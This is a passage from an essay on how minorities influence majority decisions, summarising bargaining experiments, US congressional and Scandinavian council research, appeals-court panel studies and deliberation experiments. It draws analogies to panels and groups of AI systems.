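Majority rule can also waste money by making people settle too early. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022), the amount to divide could change from round to round. Waiting for a larger amount may benefit the group, but a member of the current coalition may accept a small amount for fear of being left out of the next one. Unanimity removes that fear, and in the experiment it was more efficient than majority rule in the cases where it was predicted to be. If AI systems are deciding when to use a resource as well as how to share it, a majority coalition may act too soon.

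Communication affects bargaining differently under majority rule and unanimity. In experiments that Agranov ran with Chloe Tergiman, members could message one another before a proposal. Agranov's survey compares what followed under majority rule to an auction. Members privately told the proposer how little they would accept, and the proposer chose the partners who asked for least and kept more than proposers in groups without messages. Under unanimity, most messages were public and concerned fairness, and groups reached more equal divisions with less delay. Giving AI systems a private channel could therefore leave those who cannot propose worse off, even if no message is false.

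### Why harder games led to more equal splits

To pay as little as possible, a proposer must know which members are in a weak position, which can be hard to work out. Agranov and colleagues give an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol divide a dollar by majority vote. Alice proposes first, then Bob, then Carol, and if all three proposals fail, each receives a fixed payment. If Alice's payment is smaller than Bob's, in theory Carol gets nothing, even though proposing last seems to put her in a strong position.

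The players reason backwards from the third round, where Carol would buy Alice's vote, because it is cheaper than Bob's, and keep the rest. Bob would therefore need to offer Alice only the same small payment in the second round, and he would leave Carol out. Because Carol can expect nothing if Alice's first proposal fails, she will accept almost any offer, and Alice can take almost all of the dollar.

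To test whether people follow such reasoning, the researchers had students at the University of California, Irvine, and at Caltech play games of one, two or three rounds. The students played each game 15 or 20 times in changing groups of three, and the results come from the later plays, when the students had more experience. In the versions where students knew who would propose next, the first proposer should in theory get at least 95 percent of the prize, whatever the number of rounds.

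Actual shares were far lower and became more equal as the games grew longer. Equal splits, either between two members or among all three, rose from 22 percent of accepted first proposals in one-round games to 52 percent in three-round games at Caltech, and from 13 to 81 percent at Irvine. In three-round games, about half of the equal splits at Irvine and more than two-thirds at Caltech left one member with nothing. Longer games therefore helped the junior partner in a coalition more than they helped the member left out.

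A taste for fairness cannot explain the pattern by itself, since inequality had no measurable effect on votes in one-round games. It did affect votes in three-round games, where players struggled to tell whether they were strong or weak. Almost every Irvine proposer who sought a single partner picked the weaker one in one-round games, but proposers did little better than chance in three-round games. Given how people voted, a selfish proposer at Irvine would have done best by keeping 73 percent in a one-round game and 51 percent in a three-round game, so self-interest also favored near-equal offers in the longer game.

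The Caltech students, who tend to score higher in mathematics, found weak partners more often and made fewer equal offers. If equal sharing comes partly from confusion, AI systems that reason further ahead than people do may share less, though language models may have learned human norms of fairness from their training data. Even a capable system would have reason to make equal offers if it could not predict how the others would vote.

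### Do coalitions grow until they include everyone?

In pure conflict, a coalition of everyone, which economists call the grand coalition, has nothing to win. But when cooperation creates something new, leaving members out wastes part of the possible gain. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) asks whether members will then keep signing agreements until one covers them all. His main example is countries that link their carbon markets. Two countries may link first and then join a larger market as a bloc, so one agreement sits inside another. Every party to a new agreement must consent to it, and the parties share the gain it creates. If an agreement ends, every larger agreement built on it ends too.

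Heitzig proves that once such a process produces an agreement that covers everyone, the agreement lasts, even if a single member can end any agreement it has signed. Anyone who stood to gain by breaking up a smaller agreement inside the larger one could have done so one step earlier, and would not have signed the larger one.

Reaching that agreement is harder, because the order of signing affects the shares. In one of Heitzig's four-player examples, two players would receive 4 each if everyone signed at once. They would receive 120 each if they first signed a pact between themselves, so they have a strong reason to delay the wider agreement.

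The grand coalition is certain to form if there are only three players, or if each player's share of the gain from full cooperation is larger than anything it could win or lose through a different division. It also forms if members care little about the future and every agreement benefits those who sign it. In other cases, members might go on making and breaking smaller agreements forever. Heitzig shows that such a cycle could not follow a fixed schedule, but whether it could happen at random is an open question. Patience can make agreement harder, because members who lose little by waiting can hold out for a better share. Automated negotiators that conclude deals in seconds would be in this position.

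The model does not show that a majority coalition will eventually admit those it left out. Its agreements bind only those who sign them, whereas three systems that control a vote can bind the other two. It also assumes that members can make side payments of any size and that they all correctly predict how negotiations will unfold. Heitzig considers this shared prediction a demanding assumption for agents that different people designed independently.

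A coalition that includes every agent can still leave out people who are not agents. The model measures efficiency by the total payoff of its players, and Heitzig warns that an agreement among agents acting for different clients could serve all those clients well and still look like a cartel to outsiders. In one version of the model, the players are competing producers, whose customers would have reason to fear an agreement among all of them. A producer that cared about those customers could refuse to sign, but the others could still form a smaller cartel without it.

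## When have minorities moderated legislatures, and when were they overridden?

In the bargaining models, a majority that holds together can leave everyone else with nothing. Legislatures' proposals, votes and laws are public, so researchers can check how often real majorities do this. The most useful evidence comes from the two-party US Congress and from multiparty municipal councils in Sweden and Norway. Minorities in these bodies have often shifted policy, mostly when the majority was divided or could not act without them.

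### How often US majorities win alone

The political scientists Frances Lee and James Curry identified 254 priorities of congressional majority parties between 1985 and 2016, according to a summary of their research that the University of Maryland published in 2019. Majorities clearly achieved only 10 of these, or 4 percent, without the minority party's support.

The researchers drew up the list from leaders' opening speeches, the bill numbers reserved for leaders, and articles in *CQ Magazine*, which covers Congress. They then used press reports to judge whether the majority got a new law with most of what it wanted, got one only after dropping important demands or making large concessions, or got no law. A law counted among the ten only if the majority got most of what it wanted, most of the minority party opposed the law in both chambers, and none of the minority's top leaders endorsed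 it. The ten include the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which extended health insurance, and the second round of tax cuts under President George W. Bush.

The 4 percent figure understates the majorities' strength because it counts the 124 of 254 priorities on which they got nothing, and a bill can fail for reasons unrelated to the minority. Majorities got most of what they wanted on 50 priorities, ten of them (a fifth) without the minority's support. If compromises count too, majorities succeeded on 129 priorities and passed 28 of those (22 percent) against most of the minority in both chambers. At least one top minority leader endorsed the law in 111 of the 129 cases. Both parties became much more united over these three decades, but majorities did not get better at winning alone.

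### Did the minority change the laws it voted for?

A vote for a bill does not show that the bill moved toward what the voter wanted. If the five systems spend 5 percent on checking and C proposes 30 percent, D and E will vote for it because they prefer 30 percent to 5 percent, although C has conceded nothing. Members of Congress may support the majority's bills for the same reason, or to share the credit. House voting records partly support this objection. The House majority supplied enough votes to pass the bill by itself for about 85 percent of the laws in Lee and Curry's data on votes from 1973 to 2016, and for 60 percent of the landmark laws.

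Lee and Curry found that in every Congress, an average of more than 71 percent of minority members voted yes on the House's first vote on each bill. That vote came before any concessions the House majority might make while reconciling its version with the Senate's. Bicameralism, the division of a legislature into two chambers that must both agree, could still explain some of the minority's support, because House leaders can foresee what the Senate will demand and may have made concessions before the first vote.

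How often majorities settled for less than they wanted is better evidence about the content of laws. Curry and Lee (2022), in *One Obstacle among Many*, extended the record to 2020 and compared periods when one party controlled both chambers and the presidency with periods of divided control.

| Outcome for the majority party | One party in control | Divided control |
|---|---|---|
| Most of what it wanted | 35% | 15% |
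| Some of what it wanted | 22% | 34% |
| No law | 43% | 51% |

Under divided control, majorities had far fewer clear wins and more compromises, but the difference in complete failures was not statistically significant. An opposing party with a veto therefore seems to change many laws as well as block some. The comparison doesn't isolate the veto's effect, because majorities may choose different priorities when they expect a veto.

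A minority without a veto can gain influence if the majority is split. According to the theory of minority party capacity, a minority does best when the majority faces constraints, the minority is united, and its members would rather make laws than campaign against them. Substantive House bills from 1985 to 2006 largely fit this theory. Bills on issues that united the minority and divided the majority had about a 5 percent chance of reaching a final House vote, the same as bills on issues that united the majority and divided the minority, and higher than bills on issues with the other combinations.

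The pattern also appears in which bills became law during divided government. When the House minority was united, about 2 percent of bills on issues that a president from its party had raised in a State of the Union address became law if the majority was divided, and 1 percent if the majority was united. Among bills that had already passed the House, however, the minority's unity made little difference. Unity was also measured from past votes, which party leaders influence, so the measures do not cleanly separate what members wanted from what their leaders made them do.

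Individual laws show more directly whether a minority influenced the content of legislation. In 2006 Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency, and their leaders wanted to renew the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Many southern Republicans wanted to end a requirement that most southern states get federal approval before changing their election procedures. Other Republicans wanted to drop bilingual ballots. The Democrats were united and warned that they would oppose the bill if anyone changed it. Most Republicans voted for amendments to weaken the law, but these failed, and Congress renewed it for 25 years. The Democrats got what they wanted because they and a minority of Republicans formed a majority.

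A divided minority gets much less. In 2009 Senate Democrats needed a few Republican votes for their economic stimulus package. They negotiated with three moderate Republicans, whose votes were enough, and the other Republicans could neither block the package nor demand broader changes. The Democrats made concessions only to the senators whose votes they needed, as a proposer does in Baron and Ferejohn's model. D can therefore moderate a decision while E gets little, even if both are in the minority.

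### What a few seats changed in Swedish councils

In Congress, it is hard to separate a party's influence from that of its voters. If voters start to care more about the environment, they elect more green politicians, but they also push every other party to become greener. *Shades of Brown and Green* (Folke 2009) isolates the effect of the seats in Swedish municipalities, which use proportional representation, so each party's share of the seats roughly matches its share of the vote. A formula allocates the seats one at a time, and a handful of votes can decide which party gets the last one.

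Folke compared councils where a party had just won an extra seat with councils where it had just missed one. He used cases where a total change in vote shares of 0.25 percentage points would have altered the party's number of seats. He argued that luck decides who gets a seat this close to the threshold, so the councils on either side should otherwise be alike. Earlier studies had mostly used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, at the threshold for winning a majority, which small parties almost never approach. Folke applied it to any seat, using about 2,000 observations from nearly 300 municipalities between 1982 and 2002.

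Swedish municipalities negotiated with the national immigration agency over how many refugees to take, and the average municipality took about 59 a year. New Democracy, a populist party, wanted fewer refugees, and the Liberal Party wanted more. In a municipality of 30,000 people, moving one percent of the council's seats from the Liberals to New Democracy reduced the number of refugees by about ten a year. One seat on a 31-seat council is about 3 percent, so moving one seat between these parties would imply a change of roughly 30 refugees a year, or half the average intake.

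Folke illustrates this with two nearby towns. After the 1991 election in Oxelösund, New Democracy had two seats and the Liberals had three, and a shift of 0.1 percentage points of the vote would have reversed those numbers. In Nynäshamn in 1994, a shift of 0.14 points would have taken away New Democracy's only seat and given the Liberals a third. Oxelösund took an average of 69 refugees and Nynäshamn took 40. These two narrowly decided seats account for about three-quarters of the difference, according to Folke's estimates.

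Folke measured environmental policy with an annual ranking of municipalities in a Swedish environmental magazine. Moving one percent of the seats from most other parties to the Environmental Party raised a municipality's score by about two points on a scale of 0 to 100. An extra 5 percent of the seats would raise it by ten points, about as much as introducing an environmental information campaign. The ranking covered what municipalities did, such as recycling and buying green products, not whether the environment improved. The Conservative Party, which voters considered one of the least green, also appeared to raise the score, though that result changed more when Folke altered his method.

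Folke found that small parties changed two policies, but found no statistically significant effect on the municipal tax rate. The tax estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. They implied that moving 10 percent of the seats from the Conservatives to the Left Party would raise the tax rate by 0.3 percentage points, which is similar to the effect others had found when left-wing parties won a majority.

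The design's main assumption holds up well. Parties' seat shares jumped at the thresholds, but their vote shares did not. Councils on either side of a threshold showed a few differences in income, education and population, but these appeared or disappeared depending on whether Folke controlled for permanent differences between municipalities. Simple comparisons of seats and policy, by contrast, suggested that parties had little or no effect. They also suggested that the Liberals reduced the number of refugees when they won seats from several other parties.

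### Why focused parties did better on their own issues

Part of the explanation is that New Democracy and the Liberals were at opposite ends of the immigration debate, so a seat passing between them replaced one extreme view with another. Voters also thought both parties gave immigration unusually high importance, just as they thought the Environmental Party cared most about the environment.

The way councils form majorities may also matter. Taxes divide left-wing parties from right-wing ones, and one extra seat for a small party seldom changes which bloc is in charge. But parties within a bloc can disagree about refugees or recycling, and the governing parties on a Swedish council do not have to vote together on everything. A small party can therefore look for different allies on its own issue, or trade away its votes on matters it cares less about, much as E gave up its share of computing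 time for more checking.

Folke's evidence does not settle which explanation is right. Small parties' later seats mattered at least as much as their first, but the first should have mattered most if these parties had influence mainly by raising neglected issues in debate. In preliminary results, holding the balance of power between left and right explained only a third of the Environmental Party's effect and did not explain New Democracy's. Vote trading fits the pattern, but Folke did not observe any trades.

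A system like E might therefore achieve more by concentrating on checking than by taking a strong position on every question. This would require the group to decide several matters together, with members free to form a new majority for each. If one coalition controlled every vote, E would have nothing to bargain with.

### Keeping proposals off the agenda

A majority can override a minority without defeating it in a vote. *Setting the Agenda* (Cox and McCubbins, 2005) describes the majority party in the US House as a cartel that controls which bills reach the floor. The party's members give their leaders this power partly to block bills that would split the party.

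In the checking example, suppose A, B and C form the majority party and the group now spends 20 percent. In an open vote, C, D and E would raise this to 30. But A and B prefer 20 and make up most of the majority party, so its leaders never schedule the vote. Without D and E in the group, A, B and C would have chosen 20 anyway. The majority party has therefore overridden D and E, but the voting record doesn't show this because no vote was held.

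Cox and McCubbins measure party power with roll rates. A party is "rolled" when most of its members vote against a measure that passes. They found that House majorities are good at avoiding rolls and at inflicting them on the minority. Lee and Curry counted rolls only on bills that became law. They found that most of these laws had wide support, and that the House minority was typically rolled on fewer than 15 percent of them. On landmark laws, the minority's average roll rate was 32 percent in the House and 19 percent in the Senate.

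Roll rates are an imperfect measure of influence. They omit proposals that the majority keeps off the floor, so they understate how often the majority overrides the minority. They also record a loss for the minority even if the majority softened the bill beforehand to limit defections.

Leaders do not fully control the agenda either. Spending bills, debt limits and expiring programmes may make up as much as half of what the House considers, and leaders cannot easily ignore them. Public pressure can also push leaders to take up a bill. In 2012 House Republicans refused to negotiate over the Democrats' plan to expand the Violence Against Women Act. After losing ground in that year's elections, they let the Democrats' version come to a vote, and it passed with the support of every Democrat but only 39 percent of Republicans.

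A chamber's rules may help the minority as well as the majority. In *When Process Becomes Power*, Howard and Provins (2026) argue from data on US state legislatures that rules shape both parties' opportunities at each stage of lawmaking. If so, two minorities of the same size could have quite different influence under different rules. In a group of AI systems, the right to force a vote on one proposal might help a minority more than an extra member would.

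### Getting around the filibuster

The filibuster lets 41 of the 100 US senators block most bills, which widens the gridlock interval, the range of existing policies that the legislature can't change. But the minority's veto over nominations lasted only as long as the majority left it in place. In 2013 Senate Democrats changed the rules so that a simple majority could end debate on every presidential nomination below the Supreme Court. In 2017 Republicans extended the change to Supreme Court nominees.

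Neither change applied to legislation, but majorities can also avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority of senators pass certain laws on taxes and spending. A restriction called the Byrd rule keeps many other provisions out of these bills. Republicans used reconciliation for the Bush tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 and the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017. Democrats used it to complete the Affordable Care Act in 2010 and to pass the American Rescue Plan Act in 2021 and the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022. In July 2025 Republicans used it to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large package of tax and spending cuts, with no Democratic votes. Three Republican senators also opposed the bill, so Vice President JD Vance had to break a 50–50 tie.

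Even with this procedure, members of the majority still have to agree among themselves. Curry and Lee note that majorities very rarely pass more than one reconciliation law in a two-year Congress, although they could often attempt more. In 2017 Republicans tried to use the procedure to repeal the Affordable Care Act. Their final, much reduced proposal failed in the Senate 49 to 51 after three Republicans joined the Democrats, who could not have stopped it alone.

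Curry and Lee also examined how often the filibuster caused the majority party's priorities to fail. In the periods when one party controlled both chambers and the presidency, the majority parties had 69 priorities in total and passed no law on 43 percent of them. The filibuster caused a third of those failures, or about ten, and it did not block any majority priority between 2017 and 2020. Disagreement within the majority caused the other two-thirds of the failures. In 2009, for example, House Democrats held 256 of the 435 seats but needed Republican votes to pass a climate bill.

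These figures probably understate the filibuster's effect. Curry and Lee included bills that press coverage showed leaders had abandoned because they expected a filibuster, but they could not count proposals that leaders never announced for that reason. Their analysis of failures also leaves out laws that passed in a weaker form. In March 2018, for example, Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency but needed Democratic votes in the Senate to pass a $1.3 trillion spending bill. The final bill included more money for child care and election security, both Democratic priorities. The White House budget director, Mick Mulvaney, complained about having to "give away a lot of stuff". Abolishing the filibuster would therefore weaken the minority in negotiations but would not solve the majority's most common problem.

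### When one bloc wins outright

*Do Parties Matter for Economic Outcomes?* (Pettersson-Lidbom, 2007) compared Swedish municipalities where the left-wing bloc won just over 50 percent of the vote, and so controlled the council, with those where it fell just short. According to the published version, left-wing governments spent and taxed 2 to 3 percent more than right-wing ones, and unemployment was 7 percent lower under them. A few votes could therefore change economic policy for the whole municipality, and the losing bloc could not prevent it.

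The result for taxes is less certain. Korpi and Lakomaa (2026), in a replication study, reproduced the original analysis and then extended it. Their first reassessment, in 2014, used new data on the coalitions that had actually governed, including about a fifth of cases that the original study could not classify as left or right. Most of the effects held and some were slightly larger, but those on the income tax rate and the number of public employees did not hold.

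*The Power of Parties* (Fiva, Folke and Sørensen, 2018) found that a larger left-wing party in Norwegian councils led to higher property taxes, more spending on child care and less on care for the elderly. Some of this happened because the left gained a majority, and the rest because the council's overall position shifted while the same bloc kept its majority. An earlier version of the study also found higher user charges. The spending estimates are rather imprecise, but the results suggest that a losing bloc can still moderate policy by winning more seats.

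### Junior partners and minority governments

In a parliamentary system, the government needs parliament to tolerate it and pass its budget. If no party has a majority, a small party can gain influence by joining a coalition or by supporting a government from outside. After the 2010 British election, the Conservatives had 306 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons and formed a coalition with the Liberal Democrats, who had 57. The Liberal Democrats obtained a higher tax-free allowance on income and a referendum on changing the voting system, which they lost. Their candidates had pledged to vote against any rise in university tuition fees, but the coalition nearly tripled the maximum fee in England to £9,000.

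The Liberal Democrats moderated some of the coalition's policies but gave way on one that mattered greatly to their voters. In 2015 they lost all but eight of their seats, while the Conservatives won a majority and no longer needed a partner. Their experience shows that a party needed for a majority has bargaining power but may still not get its way on its most important issue, though a single coalition cannot show how junior partners usually fare.

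A minority government needs votes from other parties to pass any law. After Norway's September 2025 election, Engelstad (2025) expected in *Norway Election* that the Labour Party would govern alone without a majority, seeking budget agreements with other left-wing parties and compromises across the political spectrum. Up to four smaller left-wing parties were still negotiating with Labour. Each could hold out for concessions if Labour needed all of them, but would have to settle for less if Labour could turn to the right instead. The governing party usually writes the budget, so it also has some of the agenda setter's advantages.

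A party can influence policy even if the others refuse to govern with it, so leaving it out of the governing coalition is not the same as overriding it. After the centre-right parties won Sweden's national election in 1991, the Liberal leader would not appear on television with the leaders of New Democracy. Yet New Democracy's seats on municipal councils reduced the number of refugees those councils accepted.

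### Which conditions favour the minority

All of this evidence is about how much influence minorities have, not whether their values are better. On Swedish councils, the same rules let the Liberals raise the number of refugees and New Democracy lower it. In the US Senate, the filibuster stopped Republicans from restricting abortion and Democrats from raising the minimum wage.

Legislators also face elections and meet the same opponents year after year, which may give majorities a reason to compromise. In *The Electoral Costs of Legislative Action*, Algara and Ryan theorise that majority parties with strong electoral positions worry less about public support and are more willing to pass partisan bills. A majority that expects to lose power might also preserve a minority's veto so it can use it later. AI systems that meet once and never face voters would lack these reasons for restraint. The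 table rates the evidence for each condition in legislatures, and that evidence is a weaker guide to AI systems.

| Condition | The minority does better when | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's size and unity | The majority is small or divided | Disagreement within the majority caused two-thirds of its failures when one party controlled Congress and the presidency. Policy in Swedish and Norwegian councils changed when a bloc gained a majority. | Fairly strong, though the effect on Swedish income tax is in dispute |
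| Vetoes | The majority needs its consent and cannot change the rule | US majorities had clear wins on 15 percent of priorities under divided control and 35 percent when one party controlled everything. | Moderate, because majorities may choose different priorities when they expect a veto |
| Agenda control | The majority cannot keep its proposals off the floor | House majorities are good at avoiding rolls, but bills they must pass give the minority an opening. | Strong for votes in the House, weaker for the content of laws |
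| Issue focus | It cares most about an issue that divides the blocs | Folke found that a few seats changed refugee numbers and environmental policy. | Strong that the seats mattered, weak on why |
| Need for future cooperation | The majority expects to need its votes again | Algara and Ryan offer a related theory about electoral security, and the British and Norwegian cases fit the idea. | Weak |

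## How much can one dissenter do in a small panel?

On a panel of three, a member who disagrees with the other two must change at least one of their minds or lose, whereas an outnumbered party in a legislature can look for allies among many other members. The US Courts of Appeals, which rank just below the Supreme Court, decide most of their cases by majority vote in panels of three. These panels are similar in form to the mock jury of three AI models, and the courts have decided so many cases that researchers can compare panels with a certain kind of member to similar panels without one.

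### Why random assignment matters

The courts assign judges to panels largely at random, so panels with and without a certain kind of judge should hear similar cases and have similar other members. If the other two members vote differently when that judge is present, the judge's presence is the likely cause. The comparison would mean little if judges chose their own cases. For example, judges who supported affirmative action programmes, which give some preference to disadvantaged groups in jobs or university places, might ask to hear challenges to the best-designed ones. Their colleagues on those panels would then uphold more programmes than other judges did, even if nobody had influenced anyone.

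The assignment is not fully random, since judges sometimes trade places and some courts have assigned cases by filing date. Cohen and Dehejia (2025) tested whether this matters in *Judges Judging Judges*, a working paper from Tel Aviv University. Across more than 400,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020, panels of different political make-up heard similar types of case and reviewed trial judges with a similar mix of party, sex, race and age.

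Even if judges are assigned to panels perfectly at random, a black judge may also differ in party, career and outlook from the judge who would otherwise have sat, so researchers need further comparisons to learn which difference mattered.

### One judge who moved the other two

*Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts* (Kastellec, 2013) covers 182 published decisions from 1971 to 2008 on whether race-based affirmative action programmes were constitutional. Panels with no black judge upheld the whole programme in 53 percent of cases. Panels with at least one black judge did so in 27 of 30 cases, or 90 percent. Only two of those 30 panels had a second black judge.

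Part of the difference is arithmetic. If one judge always votes to uphold, only one of the other two has to agree. If each of them had an independent 53 percent chance of voting to uphold, at least one would do so in about 78 percent of cases. The real figure would be lower, because judges who hear the same case tend to reach the same view.

But the other judges also voted differently. Nonblack judges voted to uphold programmes 53 percent of the time when they had no black colleague and 81 percent of the time when they had one. After adjusting for the judges' ideology, the court and other factors, Kastellec estimated that a black colleague raised the probability of a vote to uphold by 25 to 30 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise because only 58 of the 546 votes came from nonblack judges with a black colleague. Still, a hidden factor could explain it away only if it roughly doubled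 the chance of a black judge being on the panel and predicted votes almost perfectly.

Democratic presidents had appointed most of the black judges, so party might have been the real cause. Kastellec therefore looked at nonblack Republican appointees, who were the least likely to uphold a programme. They voted to uphold 36 percent of the time when they sat with two other Republicans, and replacing one of those colleagues with a nonblack Democrat made almost no difference. The figure was 67 percent when they sat with two nonblack Democrats. When they sat with one black Democrat, it was 80 percent if the third judge was a nonblack Democrat and 86 percent if the third judge was a Republican. One black colleague therefore appeared to influence these judges more than two nonblack Democrats did, though with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

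In the voting model, E can only change which member is the median, but in these cases a lone judge seems to have changed what the median judge wanted. The study does not show that the lone judge's values were better, because such cases have no agreed right answer.

### When a lone member moves little

Cohen and Dehejia studied how often appeals panels reversed a trial judge's decision, at least in part. They classified judges by the party of the president who nominated them. In published decisions after 2000, panels with one, two and three Democrats reversed Republican trial judges 2.4, 6.5 and 13.3 percentage points more often than all-Republican panels did. Panels reversed about 37 percent of decisions in this group. Across all cases since 1985, published or not, the increases were about 1, 3 and 6 points.

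The first Democrat on a panel therefore adds 2.4 points, the second 4.1 and the third 6.8. The largest step comes when a third Democrat replaces the last Republican, so a lone Republican seems to restrain two Democrats more than a lone Democrat moves two Republicans. If judges from the same party always voted alike and ignored their colleagues, the whole change would come with the second Democrat, who gives the party a majority.

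Lone members also seem to reduce favouritism. All-Republican panels reversed Democratic trial judges 3.5 percentage points more often than Republican trial judges, and all-Democratic panels showed the same bias in the other direction. On mixed panels, the estimates imply a gap of less than one point in either direction. A lone member could reduce favouritism without persuading anyone, because its vote decides the case whenever the other two disagree. If AI systems review one another's work, one reviewer from a different developer might likewise prevent some favouritism, even if it rarely gets its way.

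The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Kastellec's cases, too, a lone nonblack Democrat barely changed how Republicans voted. The large effect came from black judges in cases about race, while Cohen and Dehejia measured the effect of party across nearly every kind of case. A lone member from a different camp may have little influence unless the difference bears on the question before the panel.

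A third study found that the number of allies a judge needs can depend on who the judge is. In *Politics, Identity, and Class Certification on the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Burbank and Farhang (2020) examined 1,344 decisions on whether a lawsuit could go ahead on behalf of a large group of people. The table gives their estimates of how often panels allowed this in published cases from 1995 to 2017, adjusted for other features of the panel and the case.

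| Number on the panel | Democrats | Women | African Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 32% | 38% |
| One | No clear change | No clear change | 54% |
| Two | 52% | 57% | Too few cases |
| Three | 64% | No cases | No cases |

Adding one African American judge to a panel made a large difference, but adding one woman did not. In the raw figures, panels with one woman allowed group lawsuits 44 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for all-male panels, but the gap disappeared after the adjustments. Women's seniority did not explain their lack of influence. Because the dataset had only four panels of three women, Burbank and Farhang could not tell whether a lone man would have had equally little influence. Their sample was also far smaller than Cohen and Dehejia's, so they could easily have missed an effect of two or three percentage points.

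Judges who were the only woman on their panel did not dissent more often than other judges, and 98 percent of the decisions were unanimous. A difference appeared only when two women sat together, so a researcher who looked only at panels with one woman might have concluded that women and men held the same views. Similarly, an AI system that votes with the other two on its panel may not share their values. Its developer can at least question it separately, which researchers cannot do with a judge.

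A small minority's influence depends greatly on whether one member can sway a panel. In a court of 15 judges, three of them women, a random panel of three includes at least one woman 52 percent of the time but has a majority of women only 8 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to panels of three drawn from 15 AI systems, three of which have better values. Those three systems can affect about half of all decisions if one of them is enough to sway a panel, but only about one in twelve if it takes two.

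### How a lone member might sway the others

A lone judge may persuade colleagues with a better argument or give them information they lack. The information explanation fits the finding that a lone judge's influence often depends on the subject. Kastellec (2020), in *Race, Context, and Judging on the Courts of Appeals*, found that one black judge raised the chance that a panel would grant relief to a black prisoner on death row by 23 percentage points, but had no such effect for other prisoners. Burbank and Farhang describe research on thirteen areas of law, which found that women influenced male colleagues only in cases about sex discrimination at work. In both examples, the lone judge may have known something relevant from experience. But Burbank and Farhang found that a black judge still made a difference to group lawsuits after they excluded every civil rights case. It is less clear what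 special knowledge would help in a dispute about insurance or securities.

The judge's presence may matter before anyone argues. Justice Antonin Scalia recalled that Thurgood Marshall, the first black member of the Supreme Court, "could be a persuasive force just by sitting there". Kastellec also describes an experiment by the psychologist Samuel Sommers, who randomly assigned people to six-person mock juries with either two black members or none, in a case with a black defendant. Nonblack jurors on the mixed juries were less likely to think him guilty even before discussion began. During the discussion, they also raised more facts and made fewer errors. Researchers cannot use court records to separate the effect of a judge's presence from the effect of the judge's arguments, because outsiders do not hear judges deliberate.

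A lone judge can also threaten to publish a dissent. A dissent may alert the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to a weak ruling, so the majority may soften its decision to avoid one. Earlier work by Kastellec supports this explanation for party differences. It found that a lone judge from the other party had the most influence when both higher courts leaned that judge's way, which is when a dissent would most threaten the majority's ruling.

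The threat of dissent does not easily explain the results on race, however. Nonblack Democrats could also have dissented from rulings against affirmative action, yet Republicans hardly moved when they sat with one. Black judges might have been readier to carry out the threat, but in Kastellec's sample a black judge wrote a dissent only once. Burbank and Farhang also mention a study of religious liberty cases in which Jewish judges voted differently from their colleagues but did not change how their colleagues voted. If the power to dissent were enough, the Jewish judges should have had some effect. Many judges may choose not to dissent because they are busy, value unanimity or dislike standing alone.

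Finally, judges could trade support across cases, as small Swedish parties may do across issues. A judge might give way on a tax case in return for a colleague's vote on affirmative action. The votes on a single case would not reveal such a bargain, so researchers would have to follow the same judges over time and see whether they gave way more often on matters they cared less about. The influence of black judges in cases about race fits this explanation and the information explanation equally well.

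AI systems on a panel could persuade one another if they read each other's reasons, but this won't necessarily help the member with better values. In Kota's experiment, models abandoned correct answers during debate, and a lone model may also conform to the majority without any new argument. Sharing information helps only if members have different information, so three models with similar training and the same documents may have little to share, while a member with its own data or tools could have more influence. A member's mere presence can affect the others only if they know who else is on the panel. The ophthalmology councils anonymised their answers, which would largely rule out this effect.

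The threat of dissent works only if a person or another system reads dissents and can overturn the decision, so it fails when the panel reports only its verdict. An AI system could write a dissent with almost no effort, which makes its threat more credible than a busy judge's. But if systems dissented in half of all cases, reviewers might stop reading. Trading across cases would require the same systems to meet repeatedly, remember their promises and have some reason to keep them. Designers can therefore strengthen or weaken a lone member's position without changing the number of votes.

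### How the decision rule changes who is heard

Appeals panels decide by majority, so court records cannot show what would happen if panels had to be unanimous. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) randomly assigned 470 people to 94 five-person groups with between zero and five women, and told each group to decide either by majority or by unanimity. The groups had to choose the fairest way to redistribute money that members would later earn by correcting spelling errors. They talked for 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot.

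The table shows the average share of the group's talking time that each man and each woman took. An equal share would be 20 percent.

| Women in the group | Each man, majority rule | Each woman, majority rule | Each man, unanimity | Each woman, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

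Outnumbered women spoke significantly less than men under majority rule. Under unanimity, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance, but with only six to ten groups of each type, a small gap may well have persisted. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for women's views on redistribution, so those views did not explain it.

Speaking less also meant having less authority. After the discussion, each member named the most influential person in the group. Under majority rule, no lone woman was named most often. In groups where women were outnumbered, a woman was named most often or tied for first 13 percent of the time under majority rule and 25 percent under unanimity. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant (2014), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, traced part of this to interruptions. Outnumbered women under majority rule received more hostile interruptions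 than supportive ones, and afterward both they and others saw them as less influential. Under unanimity, they received more supportive interruptions than hostile ones.

The rule may also have affected what groups decided. *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?* (Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert, 2013) examines how the same groups discussed children, families and people in need, which women prioritise more than men do in surveys. In groups where women were outnumbered, a woman was the first to raise one of these subjects 6 percent of the time under majority rule and 31 percent under unanimity. Under majority rule, groups with more women than men set the guaranteed minimum income $3,580 higher than groups with more men. Under unanimity, the difference was not significant. Groups with more men also appeared to choose a higher minimum under unanimity than under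 majority rule, though the evidence for this was weaker. Outnumbered women may therefore have moderated the decision when the group needed their consent.

Speaking up did not always help. Under majority rule, when outnumbered women talked more about these subjects and less about taxes and pay, their groups tended to choose a lower minimum income. This suggests that giving a minority more time to speak may achieve little if the majority can still ignore it. It does not prove that the women's arguments backfired, because the researchers did not control what anyone said.

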